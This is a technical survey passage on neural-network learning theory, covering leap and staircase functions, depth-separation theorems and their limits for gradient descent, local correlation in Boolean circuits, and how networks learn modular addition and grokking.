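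When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, each of the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at zero, they stay there. In a real network they start at around 1/√d, so the initial rate is about 1/d. For a product of k bits, the initial rate is about d^(−(k−1)/2), the same size as the Fourier gap.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 input bits and 100 hidden units on the four-term staircase. The network learned the terms one after another, from shortest to longest.

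A target meets their general condition, the merged-staircase property, if its products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property, since the single bits can come first. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ doesn't, because x₁x₂x₃ introduces x₂ and x₃ together, so w₂ can grow only after w₃ has, and w₃ only after w₂ has.

The property is necessary for learning from order d examples in the theorem's setting, a wide network in which each hidden unit contributes a small share of the output, but it is not quite sufficient. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves the target unchanged. The weights on bits 1 and 2 therefore stay equal, as do those on 3 and 4, and the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃. Almost every other choice of coefficients for the products avoids such failures. In the proof, the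 two layers are trained one after the other, and the activation is a polynomial of degree about 17 million for three relevant bits, although a version with a small technical condition covers other smooth activations. For simple staircases like the one above, the requirements on the activation are much milder.

### Leap and the cost of learning

Many targets fall between a staircase and a single product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, describe them by their *leap*. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces when the products are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ it is 4, because the last product adds four bits to the three already introduced.

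If L is the leap, the predicted number of SGD steps is about d^(L−1), or d when L is 1. Kernel methods depend instead on the number of bits in the longest product. For targets with six relevant bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are:

| Target | Leap | Kernel examples | SGD steps | SGD steps at d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ | 313 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² | 2,500 |
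| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d | 50 |

One experiment trained a network with d = 100 input bits and 300 hidden units on a target containing products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, where each product included all the bits of the one before. The loss fell in four stages separated by plateaus. The network found the first bit in roughly d steps, each of the next two groups of four bits in about d³, and the last group of five in about d⁴. It thus learned a 14-bit product that would have been infeasible to learn without the shorter products in the target. Five-layer networks showed similar plateaus, which became more pronounced as d grew from 50 to 400.

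The full prediction is a conjecture that fully connected networks whose starting weights favour no direction need this many steps, and no more, for almost all targets with a fixed number of relevant bits. Abbe and colleagues prove the upper limit only for Gaussian inputs in place of bits, and only for certain targets, such as a single product or a sum in which each product contains the previous one. Their proof also assumes that the first layer is trained before the second and that its weights are artificially kept from growing too large. For bits, the 2022 theorem establishes which targets need only order d examples, apart from its rare exceptions, and the sign SGD result covers single parities.

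The lower limit is also incomplete. Abbe and colleagues prove that when the inputs are bits, learners restricted to approximate correlations with the label need on the order of d^L queries. Like other results about averages, this does not strictly apply to SGD that sees one exact example at a time. In 2025, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* still described the cost for ordinary networks as conjectured, with proofs under specific assumptions such as noisy gradient descent on the population loss. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that reusing examples lowers the number needed to about d^(L/2), or d if the leap is 1 or 2.

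The same idea helps explain training on targets that are not parities. With Gaussian inputs, the leap also counts the power to which a new coordinate first appears. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that a target made of two ReLU units has a leap of 2. The direction halfway between the two units gives a linear signal that is visible from the start, while the direction that separates them gives only a weaker quadratic signal. Training therefore finds the shared direction first and then splits it into the directions of the two units.

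Leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits, but not how hard it is to combine them. That is reasonable when the number of relevant bits is fixed. But a target that sums P single bits, with different coefficients, and a parity of many of them has leap 1 and may still be hard to learn when P is large. The network can quickly identify the relevant bits from the single-bit terms, but it must still learn a long parity of them. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies a related class, hierarchical staircase functions, in which each new term may combine only a limited number of earlier ones. It gives a collection of d/2 + 1 products that meets the merged-staircase condition but falls outside this class when the limit is a constant.

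Even with only three relevant inputs, a network can find them and still have trouble fitting the function. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 Gaussian inputs. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units soon found the right inputs but then had trouble fitting the products, although it could easily represent them. A five-layer network fitted them better and faster, but they left the reason open.

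## What benefit-of-depth theorems say about learning

Depth helped training in the experiment by Abbe and colleagues, but most theorems about the benefit of depth concern only representation. These theorems, called *depth separations*, identify functions that a deep network can compute with few units but a shallower network can compute only with an enormous number.

A depth separation proves that a small deep network can compute a function on which shallow networks fail. It does not prove that training the deep network will reach suitable weights. In some of the best-known examples training does not reach them, for much the same reason that shallow networks fail on the function.

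### Folding an interval ten times

The tent map doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is at most ½, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Two ReLU units compute it on that interval:

T(z) = 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − ½).

The graph of T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T a second time gives two peaks, because T(z) runs through every value between 0 and 1 once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further application doubles the number of peaks. Ten applications take 20 units, two in each of ten layers, and produce a sawtooth with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces.

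With one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the graph, so the sawtooth's 1,023 bends require at least 1,023 hidden units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) generalizes this count to any number of applications. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) gives the underlying rule. If two functions have a and b straight pieces, their sum has at most a + b pieces, while their composition can have as many as ab.

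A shallow network with too few units also approximates the sawtooth poorly. A network with 100 hidden units has at most 101 straight pieces, so its graph crosses the height ½ at most 101 times, while the sawtooth crosses it 1,024 times. A counting lemma in Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) then implies that the network is on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least 40% of the intervals between the sawtooth's crossings. For finer sawteeth, this figure approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

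Telgarsky's main theorem extends the comparison to networks with several layers. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million units to reach that accuracy. At k = 10, the theorem only rules out shallow networks of up to 1,024 units, which is fewer than the deep network has. The gap is exponential, but this bound shows it only for extremely deep networks. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the lower bound also covers some convolutional networks and boosted decision trees.

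None of this involves training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as an approximation lower bound, not an optimisation theorem. One reason to doubt that training would find the sawtooth is that the folding depends on the size of the weights. If each layer computes T/6 instead of T, its output never exceeds 1/6, so the next layer uses only the rising half of its tent and folds nothing. Ten such layers produce a single tent about 0.000008 high. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* uses this example to argue that the sawtooth shows little or no benefit of depth if one measures a representation's complexity by the norm of its weights.

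### One extra hidden layer

Adding one hidden layer can exponentially reduce the width needed to approximate some functions of many inputs. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) construct a function of d real-valued inputs that depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate this function with a width of order d^(19/4). With one hidden layer, the average squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width is exponential in d.

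Two hidden layers suit this task because the first can approximate the square of each coordinate, and the second can apply a function to the sum of those squares, which is the squared distance. A network with a single hidden layer has nowhere to form that sum before applying the function. Each of its units varies in only one direction, so the frequencies in that unit's output lie along a line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir's choice of input distribution thickens each line into a tube. Their target has a lot of high-frequency content spread evenly over all directions. In high dimensions, each tube covers an exponentially small share of those directions, so it takes exponentially many tubes to cover a substantial part of them.

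*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extends the result to a more natural target, the *ball indicator*, which is 1 within a certain distance of the origin and 0 elsewhere. Eldan and Shamir's function is a combination of many thin shells, and each shell is the difference of two balls. If a network with one hidden layer could approximate every ball accurately enough with few neurons, such a network could approximate the combination too, which their result rules out.

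Parity doesn't belong on this list. Håstad proved in 1986 that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a constant number of layers need exponential size to compute it, which may be why people associate parity with depth. But a neural unit, unlike an AND gate, can add up all its inputs. Eldan and Shamir note that one hidden layer of d + 1 threshold units computes the parity of d bits, in much the same way as the ReLU zigzag in the first section. The networks that failed on parity were already deep enough to represent it, and more layers would not have made their gradients informative, because the variance bound holds at any depth.

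The known separations between one and two hidden layers also share a feature that is bad for training. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) observe in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* that these separations rely either on functions that oscillate faster as the input dimension d grows or on a required accuracy that increases with d. They then show that, for any fixed error ε, one hidden layer of width polynomial in d can approximate every function on a ball of radius 1 that depends only on distance from the origin and changes by no more than the distance moved. The degree of that polynomial is a constant times 1/ε⁹, which is 512 times the constant at ε = 0.5, so the width bound is too large to be practical. The result does show that functions of distance on this ball give no exponential separation in d unless they oscillate quickly or the required error shrinks.

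### Fractal data and vanishing gradients

Rapidly oscillating functions are hard for gradient descent to learn, as well as hard for shallow networks to represent. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proves this for data arranged on a fractal. In the simplest case, the input is one number between 0 and 1. Removing the middle third of the interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for m rounds leaves 2^m short intervals. Positive examples come from these intervals and negative examples come from the gaps. A network with 2m hidden layers of ten units can separate them perfectly. Each block of layers folds the two remaining pieces on top of each other, so the next block can process them as one.

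How well a shallower network can do depends on which gaps supply the negative examples. If most come from the wide gaps of the early rounds, a simple rule that recognises only those gaps is accurate. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an *approximation curve*, whose value P(j) is the accuracy of the rule that answers "negative" in the gaps from the first j rounds and "positive" everywhere else. The curve starts at ½ and ends at 1. It rises early if most negative examples come from the wide gaps, and stays at ½ until the last round if they all come from the narrowest.

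The curve also limits the gradient. Take a network with t layers of width w, a hinge loss, small random starting weights and biases of ½. For any round j < m that is greater than log(4tw²/δ)/log(3/2), every entry of the population gradient for the weights is at most

5·(P(j) − ½)

in absolute value, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the curve is still at ½, the gradient is exactly zero and the error is 50%.

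With 50 rounds, for example, a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 units each is ten times as wide as necessary. If all the negative examples come from the last round's gaps, the gradient at the network's starting weights is zero with probability at least 99%.

The proof uses the small total length of the remaining intervals, which is (2/3)^j after j rounds, or about two billionths after 49. A randomly initialized network has so few bends that any of them is unlikely to fall inside such a small set. When none does, the network is linear on each interval. Within an interval, positive and negative examples alternate symmetrically around the centre, so they have the same average position, and their effects on a linear function cancel.

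Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that, for this family of data sets, a stronger depth separation means a smaller gradient for a deep network at the start of training. In a strong separation, the accuracy of narrow networks falls exponentially close to 50% as they get shallower. This requires P(j) to be exponentially close to ½ well into the construction, which makes the deep network's initial gradient exponentially small.

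The gaps from round 50 are about 10⁻²⁴ wide, too narrow for ordinary double-precision numbers to resolve near 1, so nobody could run that example as stated. The theorem's bound also applies only at the starting point. Exact gradient descent stays there if the gradient is zero. For SGD, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue more informally that the loss is flat almost everywhere, so random steps are unlikely to reach a solution.

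Their experiments show a similar effect at a realistic scale. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version of the fractal with five rounds, using Adam for a million steps. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better than shallower ones and used their weights more efficiently, and a wide enough five-layer network had almost no error. Accuracy dropped sharply as the negative examples moved into the finer gaps. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, moving the negative examples made no difference to sufficiently wide networks, perhaps because its five rounds produce fairly few regions.

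### Weak approximation by a shallow network

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the pattern is general, and that gradient methods cannot train a deep network on any function that shallow networks cannot approximate at all. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for gradient descent.

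Here, a class of networks weakly approximates a target if some network in the class has a hinge loss of at most 1 − 1/r, where r is polynomial in the size of the problem. Always answering 0 gives a loss of 1.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube, and no ReLU network with two hidden layers and width 2d·α^d has a loss below 1 − 1/α. The theorem then covers gradient descent on any network, however deep, with p weights and a standard start. In T + 1 steps, the loss falls by at most

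21·B²C²·max(1, η²)·√(dp)·T²/α,

where η is the learning rate, C bounds the size of the target, and B bounds how steeply the output and its gradient vary near the starting weights. If α grows faster than any polynomial, polynomially many steps achieve practically nothing.

Like the variance bound, the proof uses the fact that the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with gⱼ, the rate at which the output changes with weight j. At a standard initialization, gⱼ varies fairly smoothly with the input, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If gⱼ correlated noticeably with the target, that shallower network would too, which contradicts the assumption. All the gradient entries are therefore tiny, so the weights barely move, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

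The cancellation is easy to see in a yes/no version of Telgarsky's sawtooth. Let the label be +1 or −1 according to the m-th binary digit of a single input between 0 and 1, so that the interval splits into 2^m stripes with alternating labels. If gⱼ changes at a rate of at most s, its averages over two neighbouring stripes are nearly equal, so they nearly cancel when multiplied by the opposite labels. Summing over all the pairs gives a correlation of at most s/2^(m+1), which is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for m = 40 and s = 1,000. A network that already computed the sawtooth would have slopes of about 2^40, so its gradients could be informative. But typical starting weights are far from those of such a network, as they are with the full parity.

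Malach and colleagues state their theorem's restrictions clearly. It assumes exact population gradients, though they say it extends to gradient descent with added noise. Extending it to SGD with one example per step would require unproven hardness assumptions, because Abbe and Sandon's construction lets that method run any efficient learning algorithm. The activation must be differentiable, which excludes ReLU in the deep network. The width 2d·α^d is exponential in the number of inputs, d, so the result is useful only when d is fixed and the target grows more complicated in another way, such as by having more stripes.

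The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, since one hidden layer can compute parity exactly and gradient descent still fails on it. Malach and colleagues prove a sharper test for classes of targets. An efficient SQ algorithm can do better than chance on every member of a class if and only if a kernel method with polynomially many fixed features can weakly approximate every member. One direction follows from taking a set of targets in the class that have almost no correlation with one another, and adding to it until every remaining target correlates with at least one member. If the set is small, its members can serve as the features. The set of all parities is far too large for this.

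The test concerns only the start of learning. A staircase function passes it because its single-bit term gives even a linear predictor an advantage, and a network can then learn terms that the kernel method could not practically learn.

The same paper gives an example in which adding a second hidden layer makes a function representable, but learning still fails. Each input consists of two strings of bits, and the label is the parity of the number of positions at which both strings contain a 1. A network with one hidden layer of polynomial width cannot even weakly approximate this function, while a network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly. But if the label depends on only an unknown subset of the positions, no efficient SQ algorithm can learn it. Malach and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every sufficiently rich class that one hidden layer cannot approximate.

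### Where training can use the extra layer

These negative results do not apply to the functions of Eldan and Shamir. Malach and colleagues observe that networks with one hidden layer seem able to approximate these functions weakly, so gradient descent might have a useful signal at the start of training, and the extra layer might provide the remaining accuracy.

Safran and Lee (2021) prove in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* that this can happen for ball indicators with a radius between 1 and 2. Their stronger network has one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units and clips its output to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights keep their random starting values, and only the output weights are trained. With high probability, gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the data have no preferred direction and meet some mild conditions.

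Without the clip, the network does provably worse. For one family of input distributions, no unclipped network of less than exponential width has a squared error below the order of 1/d⁴, though this bound still allows a fairly good approximation. A second result shows that, on different data, gradient descent needs a running time exponential in either d or the inverse square root of the error to bring the unclipped network's squared error below 1/400.

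The clip helps because the sum before it can be inexact, as long as it is at least 1 for most points inside the ball and at most 0 for most points outside.

The result shows that gradient descent can use a depth separation, but the added depth is modest. Safran and Lee acknowledge that the clipped network does not strictly have another layer, since no weights follow the clip. The hidden layer also learns no features. The theorem requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, so it is a proof of principle.

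In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) study how many examples a learner needs if its network has unlimited width and it prefers small weights. The target function applies a sawtooth with about 3d cycles to the inner product of two d-dimensional unit vectors. With one hidden layer, a learner that trades off training error against the norm of the weights needs exponentially many examples, even if it makes the best possible trade-off. With two hidden layers, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε. Parkinson and colleagues also prove that the deeper learner can learn from polynomially many examples whatever the shallower one can.

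The shallow learner fails because it can fit the training examples with much smaller weights than it needs to match the target everywhere. A rule that favors small weights therefore produces a function that fits the examples but does not match the target elsewhere.

This result is about learning, but it doesn't cover gradient descent because it assumes that the learner finds the best weights according to its rule. Parkinson and colleagues call the effect of the optimisation process a major open question. Their target oscillates faster as d grows, and fast oscillation caused trouble for gradients in the fractal and sawtooth examples. So the deeper network may need only polynomially many examples and still be impractical to train.

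### Partial signals in a tree of gates

Many rules that people call compositional are built from small steps, each using the results of earlier ones. Whether gradient descent can learn such a rule depends heavily on what the steps are. An example with four independent, uniform bits shows why. One gate combines x₁ and x₂, another combines x₃ and x₄, and a top gate combines the two results.

| Tree | Chance of output 1 when x₁ is 0 or 1 | Chance of output 1 when the first gate gives 0 or 1 | Leap |
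|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) | 25% or 62.5% | 25% or 100% | 1 |
| (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) | 25% or 25% | 0% or 50% | 2 |
| (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR (x₃ XOR x₄) | 50% or 50% | 50% or 50% | 4 |

In the AND/OR tree, each bit is correlated with the output on its own, and so is each gate. A learner that has found only the first gate predicts the output correctly 81% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering 0. In the all-XOR tree, no single bit or correctly computed gate helps predict the output without all the rest. XOR does not always prevent learning, though. In the middle tree, no single bit helps, but the first gate's result does, so a learner has to find only two bits at once.

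Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, prove a theorem that extends this to larger trees. They replace each gate with a small ReLU network and train the layers one at a time, starting next to the inputs. Gradient descent trains each layer by comparing its average output with the label. Bits and labels are +1 or −1, and the label's average is assumed to be positive or zero. The theorem requires *local correlation*, which means that the correlation between the label and every gate that affects the answer exceeds the label's average by some margin Δ. If this condition holds, the input bits are independent, and none is too close to constant, training recovers the whole circuit with high probability, using a number of examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/Δ.

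In the AND/OR tree, for example, the first gate receives one of four input patterns. When the pattern is 1, 1, the label is always 1, but for each of the other three it is 1 only a quarter of the time. Training therefore pushes the gate's output for 1, 1 away from its output for the others, which makes it an AND gate. In the all-XOR tree, the label is 1 half the time for every pattern at the first gate, so training has no signal for separating the patterns, and the next layer receives no useful input.

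In a tall tree, even AND and OR gates weaken the correlation between the input bits and the label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz limit this weakening by generating the data from the top down. They choose the label by a coin flip, pick a random pair of inputs to the top gate that produces this label, and repeat this for each gate down to the individual bits. If an AND gate must output 1, both its inputs are 1. If it must output 0, each input is 1 with probability one third. Each input therefore keeps two thirds of the gate's correlation with the label, and the same is true for an OR gate. The inputs to an XOR gate have no correlation with the label, because each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the gate outputs.

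A tree on d bits has log₂ d levels, so the correlation at the bottom is about (2/3)^(log₂ d). For 1,024 bits this is 0.017, and detecting it reliably takes tens of thousands of examples. The correlation shrinks only polynomially with d, so training succeeds in polynomial time for every tree of AND and OR gates, with or without negations, on data generated this way. But the guarantee is very loose and requires roughly 10²⁰ examples at 1,024 bits.

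Some of these trees also give a depth separation. One example is an AND of m groups, where each group is an OR of m² terms and each term is an AND of two bits. A network with one hidden layer and bounded weights needs width exponential in m to classify every input correctly with a fixed margin, while layer-by-layer training learns the deep version efficiently. According to Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, this was the first result to show both depth separation and efficient learning for the same family of data. It is consistent with the weak-approximation results, because the width bound applies only to classifying every input correctly, and even a linear predictor beats chance since every input bit correlates with the label.

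The result depends on wiring the network to match the tree, so training doesn't have to discover which bits belong together. A fully connected network would have to find the pairs in the table's middle tree among all d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs. The result also depends on training one layer at a time, which avoids the interactions between layers that make ordinary deep training hard to analyse.

Sums of products can have a similar layered structure. In the hierarchical staircase functions mentioned above, once a network has computed the earlier terms as features, the next term is a combination of only a few things it has already computed, even if that term involves many of the original bits.

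Whether a part correlates with the label depends on the inputs as well as the gates. In one of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments, the target was a parity of 5 bits among 128. A one-hidden-layer network failed to learn it when the bits were uniform but learned it perfectly when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. They also found a hint of local correlation in natural images. A network given only one 3 × 3 patch of each ImageNet photograph had the right category among its top five predictions 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

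A compact deep representation is therefore not enough for gradient descent to learn a compositional rule from final answers alone. Each part of the rule must also detectably affect the label before the network has learned the rest, either on its own or in combination with parts already learned. This signal must survive the levels between that part and the label. Learning is still possible if a third of the signal is lost at each of ten levels, but if a single level blocks it completely, the levels below get no guidance unless the training data include the missing intermediate results.

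## Modular counting and modular addition

The sum of N numbers modulo q gives a learner as little partial signal as a tree of XOR gates. If the numbers are independent and uniformly random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer. Each number x can be represented by a point on the unit circle at the angle 2πx/q, so that 0 and q share a point. Adding numbers then adds their angles, which is the same as multiplying the points as complex numbers. The point for the sum is therefore the product of N independent factors that each average 0. For q = 2, the only points are +1 and −1, and the product is a parity.

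Even so, researchers have trained networks to add 128 numbers with a modulus of almost a million. Most of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate three tasks:

| Task | Possible inputs | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers, after training on part of the table of all pairs | q² | 1 |
| Adding N numbers | q^N | 1 |
| Adding N numbers, each first multiplied by an unknown coefficient | q^N | q^N |

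The gradient-variance theorem and other bounds that average over a random target apply only when the coefficients are unknown, because known coefficients leave just one target. Plain N-term addition has known coefficients, so a hardness proof for it has to use the network's starting weights, as Abbe and Boix-Adserà's proof does for sums of +1s and −1s modulo 8. When only two numbers are added, the full addition table is small (9,409 pairs for q = 97), and the main question is how much of it a network must train on before it can fill in the rest.

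### Periodic functions with an unknown direction

A weighted sum modulo q is a periodic function of a linear combination of the inputs. Shamir bounds the gradient for targets of this form when the inputs are real numbers. The target is ψ(w·x), where ψ repeats with period 1 and stays between −1 and 1, and w has length 2r and a uniformly random direction. For d inputs, once d exceeds some constant, and for any network,

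variance across directions ≤ C·G²·(e^(−cd) + ε(r) + ε(2r) + ε(3r) + …).

Here C and c are constants, and G measures how strongly the output responds to the weights, as before. The term ε(r) measures how much of the input distribution's detail lies at frequencies above r. For Gaussian inputs, ε(r) falls so fast that the bound is of order G²·exp(−c′·min(d, r²)), where c′ is another constant. The gradient therefore carries almost no information about the direction when there are many inputs and the function oscillates quickly.

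One example can be worked out exactly. Suppose the target is cos(2πw*·x), the learner's guess is cos(2πw·x), and the inputs are standard Gaussian. Unless w or w* is very short, the squared loss is almost exactly

1 − exp(−2π²·|w − w*|²) − exp(−2π²·|w + w*|²).

The loss is zero at w* and −w*, and it has no other local minima. But at a distance of ½ from w*, the loss is only 0.7% below its plateau value of 1, and at a distance of 1 it is only about three billionths below. In high dimensions, a random start almost always lands on the plateau.

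*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, such functions with slightly noisy labels are hard to learn for all polynomial-time algorithms, not just gradient methods.

Shamir's theorem does not cover whole-number inputs, because they have no smooth density. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) explains that an older result by Yang does. By that result, an SQ algorithm needs time of order q^((N−1)/2) to predict a reasonably balanced yes/no feature of the weighted sum much better than chance. For N = 16 and q = 257, that is about 10¹⁸. For N = 1 the bound is 1, so it gives no information about the simplest case, x → ax mod q with an unknown multiplier a.

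### Multiplication by one unknown number

A single example is enough to find a. If q = 7 and the input 3 gives the answer 5, then a must be 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Euclid's algorithm finds a quickly even for enormous primes. Takhanov and colleagues nevertheless prove that the gradient is uninformative for large prime q. Its variance over a random choice of a is at most of order 1/√q, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the network's responsiveness.

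The earlier variance theorem requires orthogonal targets, and these are only nearly orthogonal. After centring and scaling, two of them typically have a correlation of about 1/√q. The proof therefore uses the Boas–Bellman inequality, which allows for correlated targets. It limits the sum of one function's squared correlations with all the targets to 1 plus the square root of the summed squared correlations between all pairs of targets. There are about q² pairs, and each contributes about 1/q, so the square root is about √q. Dividing by the q targets shows that the average squared correlation is at most about 1/√q. When Takhanov and colleagues measured the variance at random starting weights, it fell more like 1/q, as it would if the targets were exactly orthogonal.

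This guarantee is weaker than the one for parities. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of digits in q, but slowly. For a 40-bit prime, it implies only that a gradient method needs more than about 100 steps to tell different multipliers apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem is more relevant to the huge primes used in cryptography.

In one experiment, Takhanov and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on a related high-frequency wave, the fractional part of ax. When a came from a large range, the squared error never fell below 1/12, the error of always answering ½. But the run lasted only 100 steps, because each of its 100 passes used all 1,000 training examples in a single batch. In a second, more convincing experiment, they trained networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer for about 70,000 steps to predict the last bit of ax mod q. The networks succeeded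 less often as the number of digits in q increased.

### Turning numbers into angles

Two-term addition was at first known mainly for *grokking*, in which accuracy on unseen pairs can jump long after the network has fitted every training pair. Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022, after finding it in small transformers trained on tables of modular arithmetic. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) reproduced it in a network with one hidden layer, using plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and wrote down weights that solve the task.

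The solution works like a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 480°, which is the same position as 120°, or 4 o'clock. A full turn returns to the same position, so adding the angles also gives the remainder.

A network can use several clocks that run at different speeds. For speed k, let A = 2πka/q and B = 2πkb/q be the angles of the two inputs. In Gromov's network, a hidden unit adds cos A and cos B and squares the result. The square contains

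2·cos A·cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B),

and the first term on the right depends only on a + b. The output layer turns it into a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/q) for every candidate answer c. Summed over the speeds 1 to (q − 1)/2 for odd q, the scores come to (q − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −½ for every other. With q = 97, that is 48 against −½. The square also produces unwanted terms, but these largely cancel if many units share each speed and start their clocks at different positions.

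Networks with one hidden layer do find solutions of this kind. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU units on the whole table for q = 23. Each unit ended up with one speed, and together the units covered all 11. Replacing ReLU with squaring or the absolute value after training left accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with the identity or a cube reduced accuracy to about 4%, no better than chance, because the solution relies on the part of the activation that is the same for an input and its negative.

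He and colleagues also calculate what remains after the cancellation when both inputs use the same weights. The scores peak at the correct answer, with false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the main peak is at 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with extra layers or trainable input vectors need fewer clocks, with the number of speeds growing only logarithmically with q. They compare the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. Each clock narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. By their formula, with seven randomly chosen speeds and q around 1,000, there is a 90% chance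 that the correct answer leads every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For q around a million, 13 speeds are enough. Earlier researchers had described two mechanisms, the "clock" and the "pizza", which McCracken and colleagues treat as versions of this one.

None of this explains why gradient descent finds the clocks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the selection of speeds to training-data statistics that appear in the largest terms of the gradient.

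He et al. give a more detailed account for units that square their input and start with small weights. Each unit's random initial weights are a mixture of all the speeds. Every speed grows, and it grows faster if it is already strong and its input and output angles are well aligned. A small initial advantage therefore compounds until one speed dominates the unit. This growth starts soon enough to be practical when there are only two numbers to add, but the early signal is weaker with N numbers, as it is for a parity of N bits.

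Networks can also learn the multiplication table modulo a prime, in which both factors vary. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying nonzero numbers means adding exponents. Neither table should therefore be harder to learn for a network that receives each number as a separate symbol. Other tables are harder. For a³ + ab² + b modulo 97, Gromov reports that networks do not generalise even when trained on 90% of the pairs.

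### How much of the table a network must see

Early in training, a wide network behaves roughly like a kernel method whose features are set by its starting weights. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a kernel method that treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols must see at least a constant fraction of the table to predict the rest, however large q is. With less data, it can still fit the training pairs perfectly. This accounts for the first stage of grokking, in which the network memorises the training pairs but fails on the other entries.

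Once the features change, the network needs a smaller share of the table. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network with squared activations generalises from about q^(5/3) pairs if it classifies the training pairs with a wide enough margin relative to its largest weight. That is a fraction q^(−1/3) of the table, or about 22% for q = 97 and 10% for q = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that training has produced such a network. In their experiments, gradient descent with a slight penalty on the largest weight produced one for a related version of the task. The number of pairs needed for classification grew at about the predicted rate. Smaller starting weights shortened the delay before generalisation and could remove it.

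He et al. followed the process in a network trained on 75% of the table for q = 23, with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The network first memorised pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on training pairs whose mirror image was missing fell to zero before it learned them too. By step 1,000 it had fitted the training set, using clocks distorted by leftover speeds. Weight decay then removed the leftover speeds, and the test loss fell sharply until about step 10,000. After that, accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

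### Adding many numbers

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that a network with two hidden sine units can add N terms modulo q for any N. If S is the ordinary sum, one unit computes the sine of 2πS/q and the other the cosine, and the output layer combines them into the score cos(2π(S − c)/q) for each candidate answer c. A ReLU network without biases that receives counts of each number needs at least (N − q)/(q + 2) hidden units. This lower bound grows with N, but for N = 128 and q = 257 it is negative and so doesn't exclude any network width.

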